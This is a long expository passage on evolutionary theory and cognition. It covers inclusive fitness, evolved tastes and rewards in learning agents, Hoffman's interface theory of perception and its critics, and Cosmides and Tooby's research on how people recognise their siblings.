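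Gangestad and Simpson give the example of time spent hunting. The researcher estimates the hourly return from hunting, digging roots and picking fruit, calculates which division of time yields the most calories, and then measures how people spend their days. If they hunt more than the model predicts, the researcher may add a benefit the model left out, such as the mates a successful hunter attracts. The researcher seldom studies how people arrive at their decisions.

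Alexander's account of uncles shows how specific such predictions can be. In some societies a man gives his property or care to his sister's children rather than his wife's. Alexander proposed that this increases the man's inclusive fitness where husbands are often not the fathers of their wives' children. Let *P* be the probability that a husband is the father of his wife's child. His average relatedness to that child is *P*/2. He and his sister certainly share a mother, but they share a father only if their mother's husband fathered both, which has probability *P*² (ignoring other ways of sharing a father). His relatedness to his sister's child is therefore (1 + *P*²)/8, which exceeds *P*/2 only when *P* is below about 0.27. Few known societies come close to a figure that low, so relatedness alone probably does not explain the custom.

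Other findings fit better with the claim that people behave as if they maximised fitness. Irons reported that richer families among the Yomut Turkmen of Iran had more surviving children, and Borgerhoff Mulder found that Kipsigis men in Kenya who had more land also had more wives and children. But if the claim is true, behaviour should also change when the payoffs change, in whichever direction raises fitness, even in conditions that no ancestor met. The Kipsigis pattern would also appear if men simply wanted land, status and sex, so it cannot show whether they were pursuing those things or fitness itself.

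Symons objected that behavioural ecologists were studying adaptiveness, which is whether a behaviour raises fitness now, when a Darwinian should study adaptations, which selection favoured in the past. Tooby and Cosmides likewise criticised going straight from evolutionary theory to asking whether people in Idaho are maximising their inclusive fitness. They thought culture had changed human surroundings much faster than selection could adapt people to them. Their examples of behaviour that had not raised fitness included volunteering for modern wars, and they cited Symons's view that a world of true fitness maximisers would be unrecognisably different from ours. But they granted that population growth since farming began shows great success in some areas, such as producing food and preventing disease.

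Birth rates have fallen lowest in rich countries, where parents could afford to keep many children alive. A behavioural ecologist could argue that a few children with expensive educations leave more grandchildren than a larger number without. In the 1990s the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this on men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and found that those with the most children also had the most grandchildren. Evolutionary psychologists attribute such results to modern conditions, and theorists of cultural evolution attribute them to the spread of ideas about small families. Under either explanation, these men were not behaving as if they maximised fitness.

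The description would also have failed in some ancestral situations. Cosmides and Tooby expect organisms to be well adapted to situations that were common and important for their ancestors, but not to those that were rare and unimportant. Behavioural ecologists can still use the description to predict how people will forage or marry before anyone discovers the mechanism. But the whole mapping from inputs to outputs includes situations in which the sweeter food is not the better one for fitness, and there people mostly choose the sweeter food.

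### Does selection produce maximisers of inclusive fitness?

The dispute so far rests on the assumption that selection favours individuals who maximise inclusive fitness. The biologist Alan Grafen made the best-known mathematical case for this, starting from equations for how gene frequencies change. Like Hamilton, he assumed that effects on reproduction are additive, meaning that the benefit of one animal's help does not depend on whether the other animal helps too.

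A simple game shows what can happen otherwise. Two full siblings each either help the other or do not. Helping costs one offspring and gives the sibling one more, but if both help, each gains two further offspring from working together. The entries give the change in an animal's own number of offspring:

| | Sibling helps | Sibling does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Animal helps** | +2 | −1 |
| **Animal does not help** | +1 | 0 |

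In a population where nobody helps, an animal that helped would have one fewer offspring and its sibling would have one more. With *r* = 1/2, the effect on the helper's inclusive fitness is −1 + 1/2 × 1 = −0.5. If the animal maximises inclusive fitness and takes its sibling's behaviour as given, it will not help. Its sibling can reason the same way, so the two may never begin to cooperate.

Now suppose that a mutation makes its carriers always help their siblings. While the mutation is rare, a carrier's sibling also carries it half the time. Carriers therefore gain 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0.5 offspring on average, against roughly zero for everyone else, and the mutation spreads. The inclusive-fitness calculation was wrong because it left out that a gene that makes one sibling help tends to make the other help too. This omission would not have mattered without the bonus for working together,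 because carriers would then have averaged −0.5, the figure the calculation gives.

Inclusive fitness remains a good guide to small changes. A mutation that made its carriers help only one time in ten, each deciding independently, would give them 0.04 fewer offspring on average, and selection would remove it. Only mutations that make an animal help more than half the time can spread when rare here.

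We can instead describe the winning animals as maximising the number of offspring they would have if their sibling copied their choice with probability *r*. The philosophers Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens have studied games of this kind, where payoffs are not additive and whether animals maximise inclusive fitness depends on how one defines it. The biologists Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset concluded that theorists can define a quantity for individuals to maximise in such cases, but that it is the same as inclusive fitness only when effects are additive. So a mind that computed inclusive fitness in Hamilton's way, even with perfect information, could do worse than one that followed the cruder rule of helping siblings.

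### Why organisms want food as well as descendants

Perfect information is in any case not on offer, and Samuelson and Swinkels ask what preferences selection would favour without it. In their model an agent makes one choice, such as whether to eat something. It succeeds, which we can read as surviving to reproduce, with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it does not. It receives a noisy signal about each probability and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Write δ for its estimate of *p* − *q*. Success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, while the act of eating has a utility of its own, *y*. The agent therefore eats when

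*y* + δ > 0

If *y* is zero, the agent cares only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of *y* with the highest rate of success satisfies

E[*p* − *q* | δ = −*y*] = 0

This means that when the agent is undecided, eating and not eating must actually be equally good on average. An agent that interprets its signals correctly meets this condition with *y* = 0 and needs no taste for food, but one that misreads them generally needs a taste or distaste for it.

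In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent knows it exactly. The value of *q* is always 1/3, but the agent sees only a signal that is pure noise, also uniform between 0 and 1, and treats it as accurate. When the agent judges the two options equal, *p* averages 1/2, well above the true value of *q*, so the agent turns down food too often. The best correction is a taste for eating of *y* = 1/3, which raises the agent's success rate from 50% to 52.5%. An agent that knew *q* would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the taste recovers a little under half of the success lost through not knowing *q*.

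Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shapes tastes, rather than only improving beliefs, because tastes are much easier to adjust. A mutation can make carrots slightly more appealing, whereas building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would take a great many mutations. Where an individual's own judgement is nearly worthless, selection can favour a taste strong enough to override it. For example, people can put off blinking for only a few seconds, and they are unlikely ever to have good evidence that they should put it off for longer.

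In the model, tastes can also depend on circumstances that do not affect fitness. People may judge fairly reliably that a hunting trip is too dangerous, but not that food will stay plentiful, because famine can follow generations of abundance. A single level of desire for meat therefore cannot suit both the decision to hunt and the decision to eat food that is already available. Selection can improve these decisions if the sight of available food increases the desire for it, which may be why cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry.

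These results depend on the assumption that the agent applies one rule to all its signals. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this is unrealistic, but defend it by arguing that any brain must process information coarsely compared with the variety of situations it meets. Success also keeps its utility of 1 throughout, so organisms in the model still want offspring, but have a reason to want other things as well.

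### Rewards for an agent that learns

Most animals learn during their lives, so selection can act on what they find rewarding and leave the rest to experience. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward for such an animal as

*r*\* = arg max over *r* of E[*F*(*h*)]

Here *h* is the whole history of an agent that learns with reward *r* in an environment drawn at random from some range, *F*(*h*) is the fitness it achieves over that history, and E is the average. The agent learns to collect as much *r* as it can, and *r*\* is the reward that leads to the highest average fitness when the agent pursues it. The candidates include a reward equal to fitness, so *r*\* can't do worse than that reward. Singh and colleagues ran simulations to find out whether *r*\* does better.

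One of their worlds is a 6 × 6 grid divided by barriers into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the two corners vary from one agent's life to the next. Eating relieves hunger for a single step and adds one to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent starts without knowing where anything is. It estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation, and revises these estimates after every step of its 75,000-step life.

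Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An agent is hungry nearly all the time, so what matters most in the top row is how the reward depends on thirst. The difference of 0.04 is a penalty for being thirsty, although thirst is not part of fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had such a penalty, and results peaked sharply when the penalty was 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but it then ate too rarely. With the penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward at once, whereas an agent rewarded only for eating has to learn that drinking leads to a meal several steps later.

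Agents that received a positive reward for eating and zero for everything else did very badly. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because the agents explored too little. If being hungry carries a small negative reward, an agent soon rates the actions it has tried below those it hasn't, so it tries new ones.

The simulation also separates the contributions of selection and learning. Water is necessary in every version of this world, and the best reward reflects that. Its location differs between lives, so each agent has to learn it. Both the reward and the learned estimates affect a mature agent's behavior, and neither measures fitness.

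In a second experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put an agent in a small world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. Whenever the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors, and the agent could see it only when standing on its square. The agent planned using a model of its world that kept no memory of which corridors it had just checked, so it went on expecting worms where it had found them before. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating ate 1.09 worms on average, one that moved at random ate 60.5, and one with the best reward ate 408.7. The best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the agent had not recently done in that place, which resembles curiosity.

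The margin is so wide partly because the experimenters built a world in which this agent's weakness is disastrous. They also chose which features a reward could depend on, and included novelty because they expected it to help. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how far the result depends on the agent's limits. They let the agent see the worm from anywhere and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that could not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. At intermediate depths a reward for novelty helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning did. From eight steps upwards the agent could foresee a meal from any position, and a reward based only on eating was already the best possible. An animal deciding what to eat would need to plan across two generations to foresee its grandchildren in the same way.

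## Does perception report fitness or surfaces?

An animal that never calculates its inclusive fitness may still have senses that track what is good for it. In *Computational evolutionary perception* (2012), the psychologists Donald Hoffman and Manish Singh argue that human senses do this, and that Marr therefore misdescribed the task of human vision. They base their case on Marr's own account of the housefly.

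Marr held that human vision, unlike the fly's, normally delivers "a true description of what is there". But natural selection favoured both kinds of vision because they were useful, so Hoffman and Singh ask why only ours should describe the world truly. Marr's only answer was a brief remark that objective descriptions allow more flexible behaviour. Later vision scientists mostly assumed that more accurate perception is more useful.

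### Payoffs and percepts

To separate usefulness from accuracy, Hoffman and Singh define a fitness function:

*f*: *W* × *O* × *S* × *A* → ℝ

The function *f* assigns a number of "fitness points" to each combination of a possible state of the world (from the set *W*), an organism (*O*), a state that organism can be in (*S*) and a kind of action (*A*). A steak is worth many points to a hungry tiger looking for food, none to a sated tiger looking for a mate, and none to a cow in any state. The steak has the same shape and weight in every case, so its payoff must be distinct from its physical properties. The points are a stand-in for inclusive fitness, because they come from single encounters and leave out effects on relatives.

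Many vision scientists now develop Marr's approach with Bayesian models. These combine how well each possible scene would explain the image with how common such scenes are. They then choose one scene by considering how bad each possible mistake would be, a step Marr's stereo theory left out. Hoffman and Singh object that these models still judge mistakes by how far the chosen scene departs from the true one, and that they assume the true scene is among the candidates. Their alternative, computational evolutionary perception, drops this assumption. In their theory, the mapping from world to percepts evolves to carry more information about expected payoffs, and the percepts need not resemble anything in the world.

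They call such a mapping, *P*: *W* → *X*, a perceptual strategy, where *X* is the set of possible percepts. They sort strategies into four classes by what the percepts are and whether *P* preserves the world's structure, such as the order of quantities from small to large:

| Class | Percepts | Structure of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Naive realist | The same set as *W* | Preserved |
| Strong critical realist | Part of *W* | Preserved |
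| Weak critical realist | Need not be part of *W* | Preserved |
| Interface | Need not be part of *W* | Need not be preserved |

Each class includes the ones above it, and a strict interface strategy belongs only to the last. To take temperature as a rough example, a weak critical realist's percepts would be like the heights of a mercury column, which are not temperatures but come in the same order. A lamp that glows green in a comfortable room and red in one that is too hot or too cold is a strict interface, because it gives the two extremes the same colour. The name comes from the computer desktop, where an icon helps the user open a file but its colour and position don't show how the computer stores the file.

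### When payoff labels win

In this invented example, a territory contains a quantity *q* of some resource, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. The payoff is 50 − |*q* − 50|, which is highest at 50 units and zero at 0 and 100. An observer must choose between two such territories and can give each one only one of two labels.

If the observer labels territories by quantity, as above or below 50, territories under either label yield 25 on average. The labels therefore don't help it choose, and its expected payoff is 25. Suppose it instead labels them by payoff, as "good" if *q* lies between 25 and 75 and "bad" otherwise. Good territories yield 37.5 on average and bad ones 12.5. At least one of the two territories is good with probability 3/4, so the observer's expected payoff is 3/4 × 37.5 + 1/4 × 12.5 = 31.25.

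An observer that saw the exact quantity would earn 33.3, more than with either kind of label, because it could work out each payoff from the quantity. The payoff labels earn more than the quantity labels only because two labels are too few to record the quantity in useful detail. Hoffman (2016) includes this qualification in *The Interface Theory of Perception*, where he reports that in his group's simulations accurate perceptions were never fitter, and were generally less fit, than inaccurate ones "of equal complexity" that were tuned to fitness.

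In Hoffman and Singh's example, an observer sees the quantity in a territory as one of four colours, and payoff peaks at 25 and 75 units. Colours that change at 25, 50 and 75 preserve the order of quantities, but the average payoff is the same for all four. An observer using them cannot choose between a territory with 48 units, where the payoff is low, and one with 71, where it is high. An observer whose colours follow payoff sees the first as red and the second as green. The order-preserving observer does badly partly because of where its colours change. If they changed at 12.5, 37.5 and 62.5, they would still preserve the order, but 48 would fall in a low-payoff band and 71 in a mostly high-payoff one.

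In the simulated contests, two organisms with different strategies take turns choosing territories and collecting the payoffs. Hoffman, Singh and Mark report in *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* that strategies tuned to fitness can drive accurate ones to extinction, both in these games and in genetic algorithms, where strategies mutate and the more successful ones leave more copies. The outcome depends on how the payoff changes with the amount of the resource. If more were always better, labels that followed payoff would also follow quantity. Hoffman's group expects payoffs that peak at intermediate amounts to be common, since an animal can die from too little or too much water or salt.

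### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, offer a general proof that compares two strategies. Both have the same senses and know how common each state of the world is and what its payoff is. Given a sensory signal, the "Truth" strategy finds the most probable state and acts on that state's payoff. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could have produced the signal, weighted by their probabilities.

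In one of their examples, there are three foods and two signals:

| Food | How common | Chance of signal 1 | Chance of signal 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Signal 1 most probably comes from food B (9 chances in 13), and signal 2 from food C (3 in 5). Offered one item with each signal, the Truth observer compares the payoffs of B and C, which are 4 and 3, and takes the item with signal 1, whose average payoff is 5. The Fitness-only observer takes the item with signal 2, whose average payoff is 6.6 because it has a one-in-five chance of being food A.

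The two observers in this example have equally accurate information about the foods. The Truth observer loses because it ignores every possibility except the most likely one. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home because the chance of rain is only 40% may be making the same mistake, even if they know as much about the weather as someone who takes one. The theorem is therefore better evidence against acting on a single best guess than against representing the world.

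The theorem states that, over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

(*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of sensory states. This is 0.5 for five states, 0.8 for eleven and 0.98 for 101. Prakash and colleagues reach it by counting how often the two strategies would share a favourite signal if all pairs of favourites were equally likely. They allow payoffs to jump about arbitrarily from one state of the world to the next, and for such payoffs the count may be reasonable. Where similar quantities bring similar payoffs, the most probable state is usually a fair guide to the average, and the two strategies should agree much more often. A probability taken over all mathematically possible payoffs does not tell us how often the strategies would differ for the payoffs that organisms meet.

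Prakash and colleagues also argue that the theorem still holds if payoffs change over time, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. The argument works for their Fitness-only observer, which still has the probabilities of the various foods and can use them to recalculate its averages. An observer that had only the labels "good" and "bad" could not recalculate them, because it would no longer know which territories had too little and which had too much.

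### Which way to correct

*The interface theory of perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015) set out the whole view, and ten groups published commentaries on it. In one of them, Barton Anderson, who studies visual perception, argued that payoffs that peak in the middle support the opposite conclusion. If a dish with too little salt tasted the same as one with too much, the cook would know something was wrong but not whether to add salt or dilute it. An animal that regulates its salt or water has the same problem. It may prefer an intermediate level, but it has to perceive levels in order from low to high to know which way to correct.

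In a modified version of the invented example, the observer has a single territory and may raise its quantity by 25, lower it by 25 or leave it alone. With quantity labels, it raises anything below 50 and lowers anything above. The result always lies between 25 and 75, which yields 37.5 on average. With payoff labels, it leaves a good territory alone and averages 37.5 there too, but it can't tell whether a bad territory's quantity is too low or too high. If it adds 25, half of the bad territories improve to an average of 37.5, while the other half go above 100 and yield nothing. Bad territories therefore average 18.75, and the overall average is about 28.1. If the observer may first choose between two territories and then adjust the one it picked, quantity labels still do better, averaging 37.5 compared with about 32.8 for payoff labels.

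Hoffman and his co-authors replied that the question of tracking utility is the same whether an animal adapts within its lifetime or over generations. They are right that payoffs still decide the contest. Raising and lowering are different actions, so each has its own payoff function in Hoffman and Singh's notation, and lowering begins to have the higher payoff at 50. But here payoffs favour the labels that follow quantity. Anderson's case shows that selection for payoff can produce perception that preserves the order of things in the world, depending on what actions the animal can take.

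### Many goals and one set of senses

Hoffman and Singh had already considered animals with many kinds of action. Such an animal might evolve a separate representation for each kind, though at some point it would need too many. Or it might use a few general representations, each a compromise between several payoff functions, much as a regression line is fitted to scattered points. They saw "no principled reason" why such a compromise should be any closer to the truth, but left the question open until someone modelled it.

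*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. If the frog's perception tracked only whether its eggs would hatch, fresh water and very salty water would look the same. But the frog also eats fly larvae, and the most nutritious ones live in fresh water, so it could not tell which pools had the best food.

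In simulations by Berke and colleagues, resources come in 11 quantities, and each agent sees every quantity as either red or green. An agent's assignment of colours counts as accurate if all the reds lie on one side of all the greens, which is true of only about 1% of possible assignments. Each of 1,000 agents makes 100 choices, knowing each time which payoff function applies. Agents with higher totals leave more offspring, and the colour assignments occasionally mutate. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of payoff functions.

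With a single payoff function, an accurate strategy was the most common one at the end of only 8% of simulations. The figure rose to 12% with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. But accuracy did not require many functions. In a second set of simulations with only two, accurate strategies emerged every time when the functions overlapped by about 10%, in 91% of runs when they overlapped by half, and in 10% when they were almost identical.

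These results answer the regression-line argument quite well. A hungry animal gains nothing from knowing how useful an apple is on average for eating, throwing and everything else. It needs a percept it can use one way when hungry and another way when attacked. If similar quantities have similar payoffs, a label that groups neighbouring quantities will be somewhat useful for most purposes, while a label that groups the two extremes is useful only when the extremes also have similar payoffs.

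The simulations also assume that each agent keeps the same colours whatever its current goal. If hunger changed how an apple looked, an animal could switch between several interfaces and would not need an accurate one. Berke and colleagues argue that human perception is mostly closed to such influence. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Some psychologists have reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect disappeared when experimenters gave participants another explanation for the backpack. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the issue is controversial and that their conclusion depends on how it is resolved. They also accept that an animal that perceives more dimensions than it has tasks could devote some of them to particular tasks. Interface theory may be right, they concede, for a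 dung beetle that has only one use for its ball of dung.

The philosopher Manolo Martínez had reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), where he argued that Hoffman's argument works only under very restrictive conditions. Berke and colleagues know of only one other earlier paper that took the variety of an animal's goals into account.

### Whether there are surfaces at all

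Hoffman and his colleagues also draw a much stronger conclusion, that perception may be altogether the wrong language for describing reality. Hoffman and Singh write that objects are representations and do not exist in objective reality, at least not as we intuitively think of them. They suspect that space is likewise a code for expected payoffs, and note that nothing in modern physics corresponds directly to tables and chairs. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) ask whether the symmetries, geometries and orders that structure our experience describe reality.

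The simulations cannot test this claim. Each one starts with a world that contains resources in ordered quantities and tests whether an observer perceives the order. An observer that doesn't has missed something that exists in the model. Berke and colleagues start with the same kind of world, so their results do not refute the stronger claim either, although they conclude that people perceive the world "as it is". Their accurate strategies divide a single scale into two parts, which is far less than seeing the shape of a surface.

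According to its published abstract, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* starts from the assumption that perception infers states of the objective world. An argument can legitimately assume a view in order to show that it leads to trouble, but this theorem shows that one way of using those inferences yields higher fitness than another. At most, this removes one reason for trusting perception, the idea that selection must favour accuracy. Perception could still be accurate without that reason.

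The evidence for natural selection poses another difficulty, because biologists gathered it by looking at animals, fossils and islands. Hoffman and Singh reply that scientists can propose theories of the objective world and test their predictions, and that measurement goes beyond what we see. For example, the stars all look about equally far away, but astronomers have found that they are not. Yet Hoffman and Singh also say that scientific measurements often take their framework, including its three dimensions, from perception. If that makes us doubt that tables exist, it should also make us doubt that organisms competing for territories exist, and the argument assumes they do.

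According to Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), the philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected that Hoffman and his colleagues in effect argue for accurate perception of payoffs, a charge they had replied to in 2015. In the invented example, the label "good" reliably indicates that a territory's quantity lies between 25 and 75, but not where in that range it lies.

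### What remains of Marr's choice

Marr's theory does not require any claim about reality beyond measurement. Anderson proposed judging perception by comparing it with other ways of measuring the same thing. By that standard, stereo vision succeeds if the distances we see agree well enough with those we measure with a ruler. Even if rulers and eyes both belong to an interface, the theory still correctly describes how one part of that interface relates to another.

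The claim about tasks is a more serious challenge, because it means Marr cannot simply assume that a more advanced visual system is a more truthful one. But a description of what an observer computes still has to include surfaces or quantities. Even the observer with payoff labels sorts territories by whether they hold between 25 and 75 units, so a theorist has to mention those quantities to state the mapping. The payoffs explain why the boundaries lie there, and would also help explain why an animal distinguishes some quantities more finely than others, a question that Marr's preference for objective description leaves open.

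A model now supports Marr's remark about flexibility in human vision, though it covers only a single scale with two labels. In the model, accuracy depends on how many different uses an animal has for the same percept. Finding out what people use depth perception for is much easier than working out what each use contributed to their ancestors' fitness.

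## How evolutionary psychologists derive tasks from fitness

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby denied that organisms compute fitness, but they thought Marr had left out an important step, which was to use the theory of natural selection to work out which problems our ancestors had to solve in order to reproduce. They argued that researchers should start there and then analyse each problem as Marr analysed stereo vision. Fitness helps the researcher find the task, but the statement of the task need not mention it. This approach is the core of what is now called evolutionary psychology.

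### Marr's method with ancestors added

In *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) took an argument about design from Marr. Information-processing devices solve problems because of their structure, so to explain that structure we need to know which problem a device solves and why it solves that one rather than another. We can't learn this from the hardware, because bats echolocate, spiders spin webs and people talk with much the same nerve tissue.

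Marr's constraints on stereo vision came from the physical world, where surfaces are mostly smooth. Cosmides and Tooby argued in 1987 that natural selection supplies constraints too. By Hamilton's rule, for example, selection cannot favour a program that makes an animal help a relative when the cost to the animal exceeds the benefit to the relative multiplied by their relatedness. This inequality defines which behaviour is adaptive, but they held that a complete computational theory must also list what the animal has to find out in order to behave that way: who its relatives are, how closely related each one is, and the cost and benefit of an act. A proposed mechanism is then adequate only if it could solve the problem with the information available.

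They also count a problem as adaptive only if it recurred over many generations and solving it promoted reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides (2000), in *Toward Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain*, define a mechanism's function as the way it caused its own spread in ancestral environments. Reading and playing the piano are not adaptive problems, however much we value them. Similarly, a hair-dryer can dry fruit, but its design would be hard to understand if we assumed it was made for that.

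On these grounds Cosmides and Tooby criticised Marr's account of the cash register. He derived addition from rules that shoppers feel are appropriate, so "the buck stopped at intuition". They explained the intuition by arguing that our ancestors had been exchanging goods and favours for at least two million years, long enough for selection to build mechanisms for exchange. If they are right, we know why shoppers accept the rules, but Marr's derivation of addition from those rules stays the same. Their evolutionary explanation is more useful where a theorist has no agreed rules to start from, as with feelings towards relatives.

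They also suggested that Marr's computational level corresponds roughly to what biologists call ultimate explanation. This conflates why an animal came to have a certain problem with what solving that problem requires, a distinction they had made in their 1987 account.

### How people recognise their siblings

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, applied the method from Hamilton's rule through to data on living people. They first reasoned that recognising siblings would have increased our ancestors' inclusive fitness by letting them direct help to siblings and avoid having children with them. Having children with a sibling is risky because many harmful gene variants do damage only in a person who has two copies, and at any given gene, a child of full siblings has a one-in-four chance of receiving the same ancestral copy from both parents.

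A child can judge relatedness only from cues, and could not learn from experience which cues to trust, because checking one would require already knowing who the child's relatives were. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people must inherit a sensitivity to particular cues, and they looked for cues that would have been reliable among foragers. The best is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. Only older siblings can use this cue, since a younger child was not yet born when the older one was a baby. The younger child can instead use the number of years the two have lived together while their parents were looking after them.

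In their model, the mind combines these cues into a kinship index, a single number for each familiar person. A higher index makes us more willing to help that person and more averse to sex with them. Suppose a girl is six when her brother is born and leaves home at eighteen. She saw him as a newborn, so her index for him is high from the start. His index for her depends only on the twelve years they lived together, so it may be lower, although each is equally related to the other.

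The model led to three predictions. Among people who lack the newborn cue, those who lived with a sibling for longer should be more altruistic towards that sibling, more disgusted by the idea of sex with them, and more inclined to condemn sibling incest between other people. The newborn cue should have the same three effects. For people who have that cue, the number of years lived together should matter much less, or not at all.

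More than 600 people took part. To measure altruism, 154 of them answered questions about 287 siblings in total, reporting how many favours they had done each one in the past month and rating their willingness to donate a kidney to that sibling from 0 to 6. Others rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling. In another questionnaire, people ranked 19 acts by moral wrongness, including brother-sister sex and brother-sister marriage. Lieberman and colleagues scored the newborn cue indirectly, counting it as present if the participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same biological mother.

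The table gives the correlation between years together and each measure:

| Measure | Newborn cue absent | Newborn cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

The last row leaves out women because nearly all of them gave the highest possible rating. All four measures follow the predicted pattern, though the interaction between the two cues was not statistically significant for moral opposition, where the sample was only 74 people. The effects are moderate. A correlation of 0.41 means years together account for about 17% of the variation in altruism. People without the newborn cue needed about 14 to 18 years with a sibling to reach the levels of people who had it.

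Only older siblings can have both cues, so Lieberman and colleagues also analysed them separately, using 128 pairs. The newborn cue's correlation with altruism was 0.32, and it fell to 0.22 after they controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and altruism fell from 0.24 to 0.04 after they controlled for the newborn cue. Fewer than 30 of these pairs lacked the newborn cue, so the comparison depends on a small group.

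Years together might simply reflect a stable or traditional family. If so, people who lived longer with a same-sex sibling should also condemn incest more strongly, but the correlation was −0.01. Lieberman and colleagues thought this ruled out all such explanations. But the correlation came from only 30 people, so the true value could plausibly be as high as about 0.35, close to the 0.38 they found for opposite-sex siblings.

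The participants with step- or adoptive siblings are the most informative about what the mechanism computes. They believed these siblings were not genetic relatives, yet years together still predicted both their altruism and their sexual aversion. The index is a proxy for relatedness, and people keep using it even when it doesn't match their actual relatedness. Suppose such a person treats a stepbrother as if relatedness were 1/2, and gives up one offspring so that he can have three more. The estimated effect is a gain of 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, but the true relatedness is zero, so the actual effect is a loss of 1.

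The evidence for a single index is weaker. Lieberman and colleagues argue that if each cue acted separately on altruism and aversion, the effects of the cues would add up. Instead, one cue cancels the other. But altruism and aversion could each have their own estimator that combines the cues in this way. The altruism and aversion data also seem to come from different participants, so they cannot show whether the two rise and fall together in the same person.

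Later studies have given the account mixed support. Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, tried to replicate the altruism results and found that both cues matter in more than one culture. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also concludes that living together has more influence than genetic relatedness. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, confirmed that the newborn cue is important but disagreed about timing. Lieberman and colleagues had found that total years together predicted people's feelings better than the age at which siblings began living together. Luo predicted and found that men without the newborn cue were more averse to incest if they and their sister were less than about three years apart in age, which suggests a sensitive period in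 early childhood.

Contrary to the 2007 finding, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that years spent with a same-sex sibling affected disgust and moral judgement, while years with an opposite-sex sibling did not have the same effect. The data were too few to refute the 2007 finding, but the comparison between same-sex and opposite-sex siblings needs a larger test.

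### Did Marr need the history?

In a 2015 paper, Barton Anderson argued that vision science needs evolutionary history too. Marr's top level explains what the brain does by its purpose, he said, and we can attribute purposes to an organism's abilities only if we know how those abilities arose. He concluded that to separate "natural tasks", the abilities that selection shaped, from by-products, vision scientists must reconstruct the fitness function on which selection acted. He thinks a Bayesian model in which people's behaviour is rational given some goal isn't enough, because the modeller chose the goal.

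Reading shows the danger of inferring a mechanism's purpose from what it does well. A modeller might well show that skilled readers move their eyes in the best way for taking in text. But writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for selection to have built complex machinery for reading. If we took reading to be the purpose of the mechanisms involved, we would expect features they lack.

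Yet Marr's method would still yield a sound computational theory of reading, covering which marks a reader maps to which letters and why that mapping suits the way people write. We need history only for the further claim that people have the mechanism because it does this job. Marr likewise relied on patients' present abilities and on physics, and didn't need to know about anyone's ancestors' reproductive success.

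His choice of tasks was also fairly safe. Tooby and Cosmides themselves point out that a modern scientist faces much the same problems in seeing as a Pleistocene hunter-gatherer did, so the everyday notions of function that perception researchers use are "not a problem". They think ancestral conditions matter more as research moves from basic perception towards social life.

If Anderson's requirement means calculating how much each visual error would have reduced the number of offspring, even the kin-detection study doesn't meet that standard. Lieberman and colleagues needed to know only that helping siblings could raise fitness and that having children with them would usually lower it. Marr could have given an equally rough evolutionary argument for depth perception, perhaps that it helps prevent falls from cliffs, without changing his theory.

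The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the opposite extreme from Anderson and argued that psychologists can do without Darwin. More than two centuries before *On the Origin of Species*, William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood. Cosmides and Tooby also use the heart as an example, pointing out that nobody would look for the physiology of its contractions without first knowing that it pumps. This is a good reason to begin with function, but Harvey discovered the function by studying hearts and blood. Cosmides and Tooby open their argument with Marr's remark that we cannot understand birds' feathers without aerodynamics, but this also supports Fodor's view, because aerodynamics is a branch of physics.

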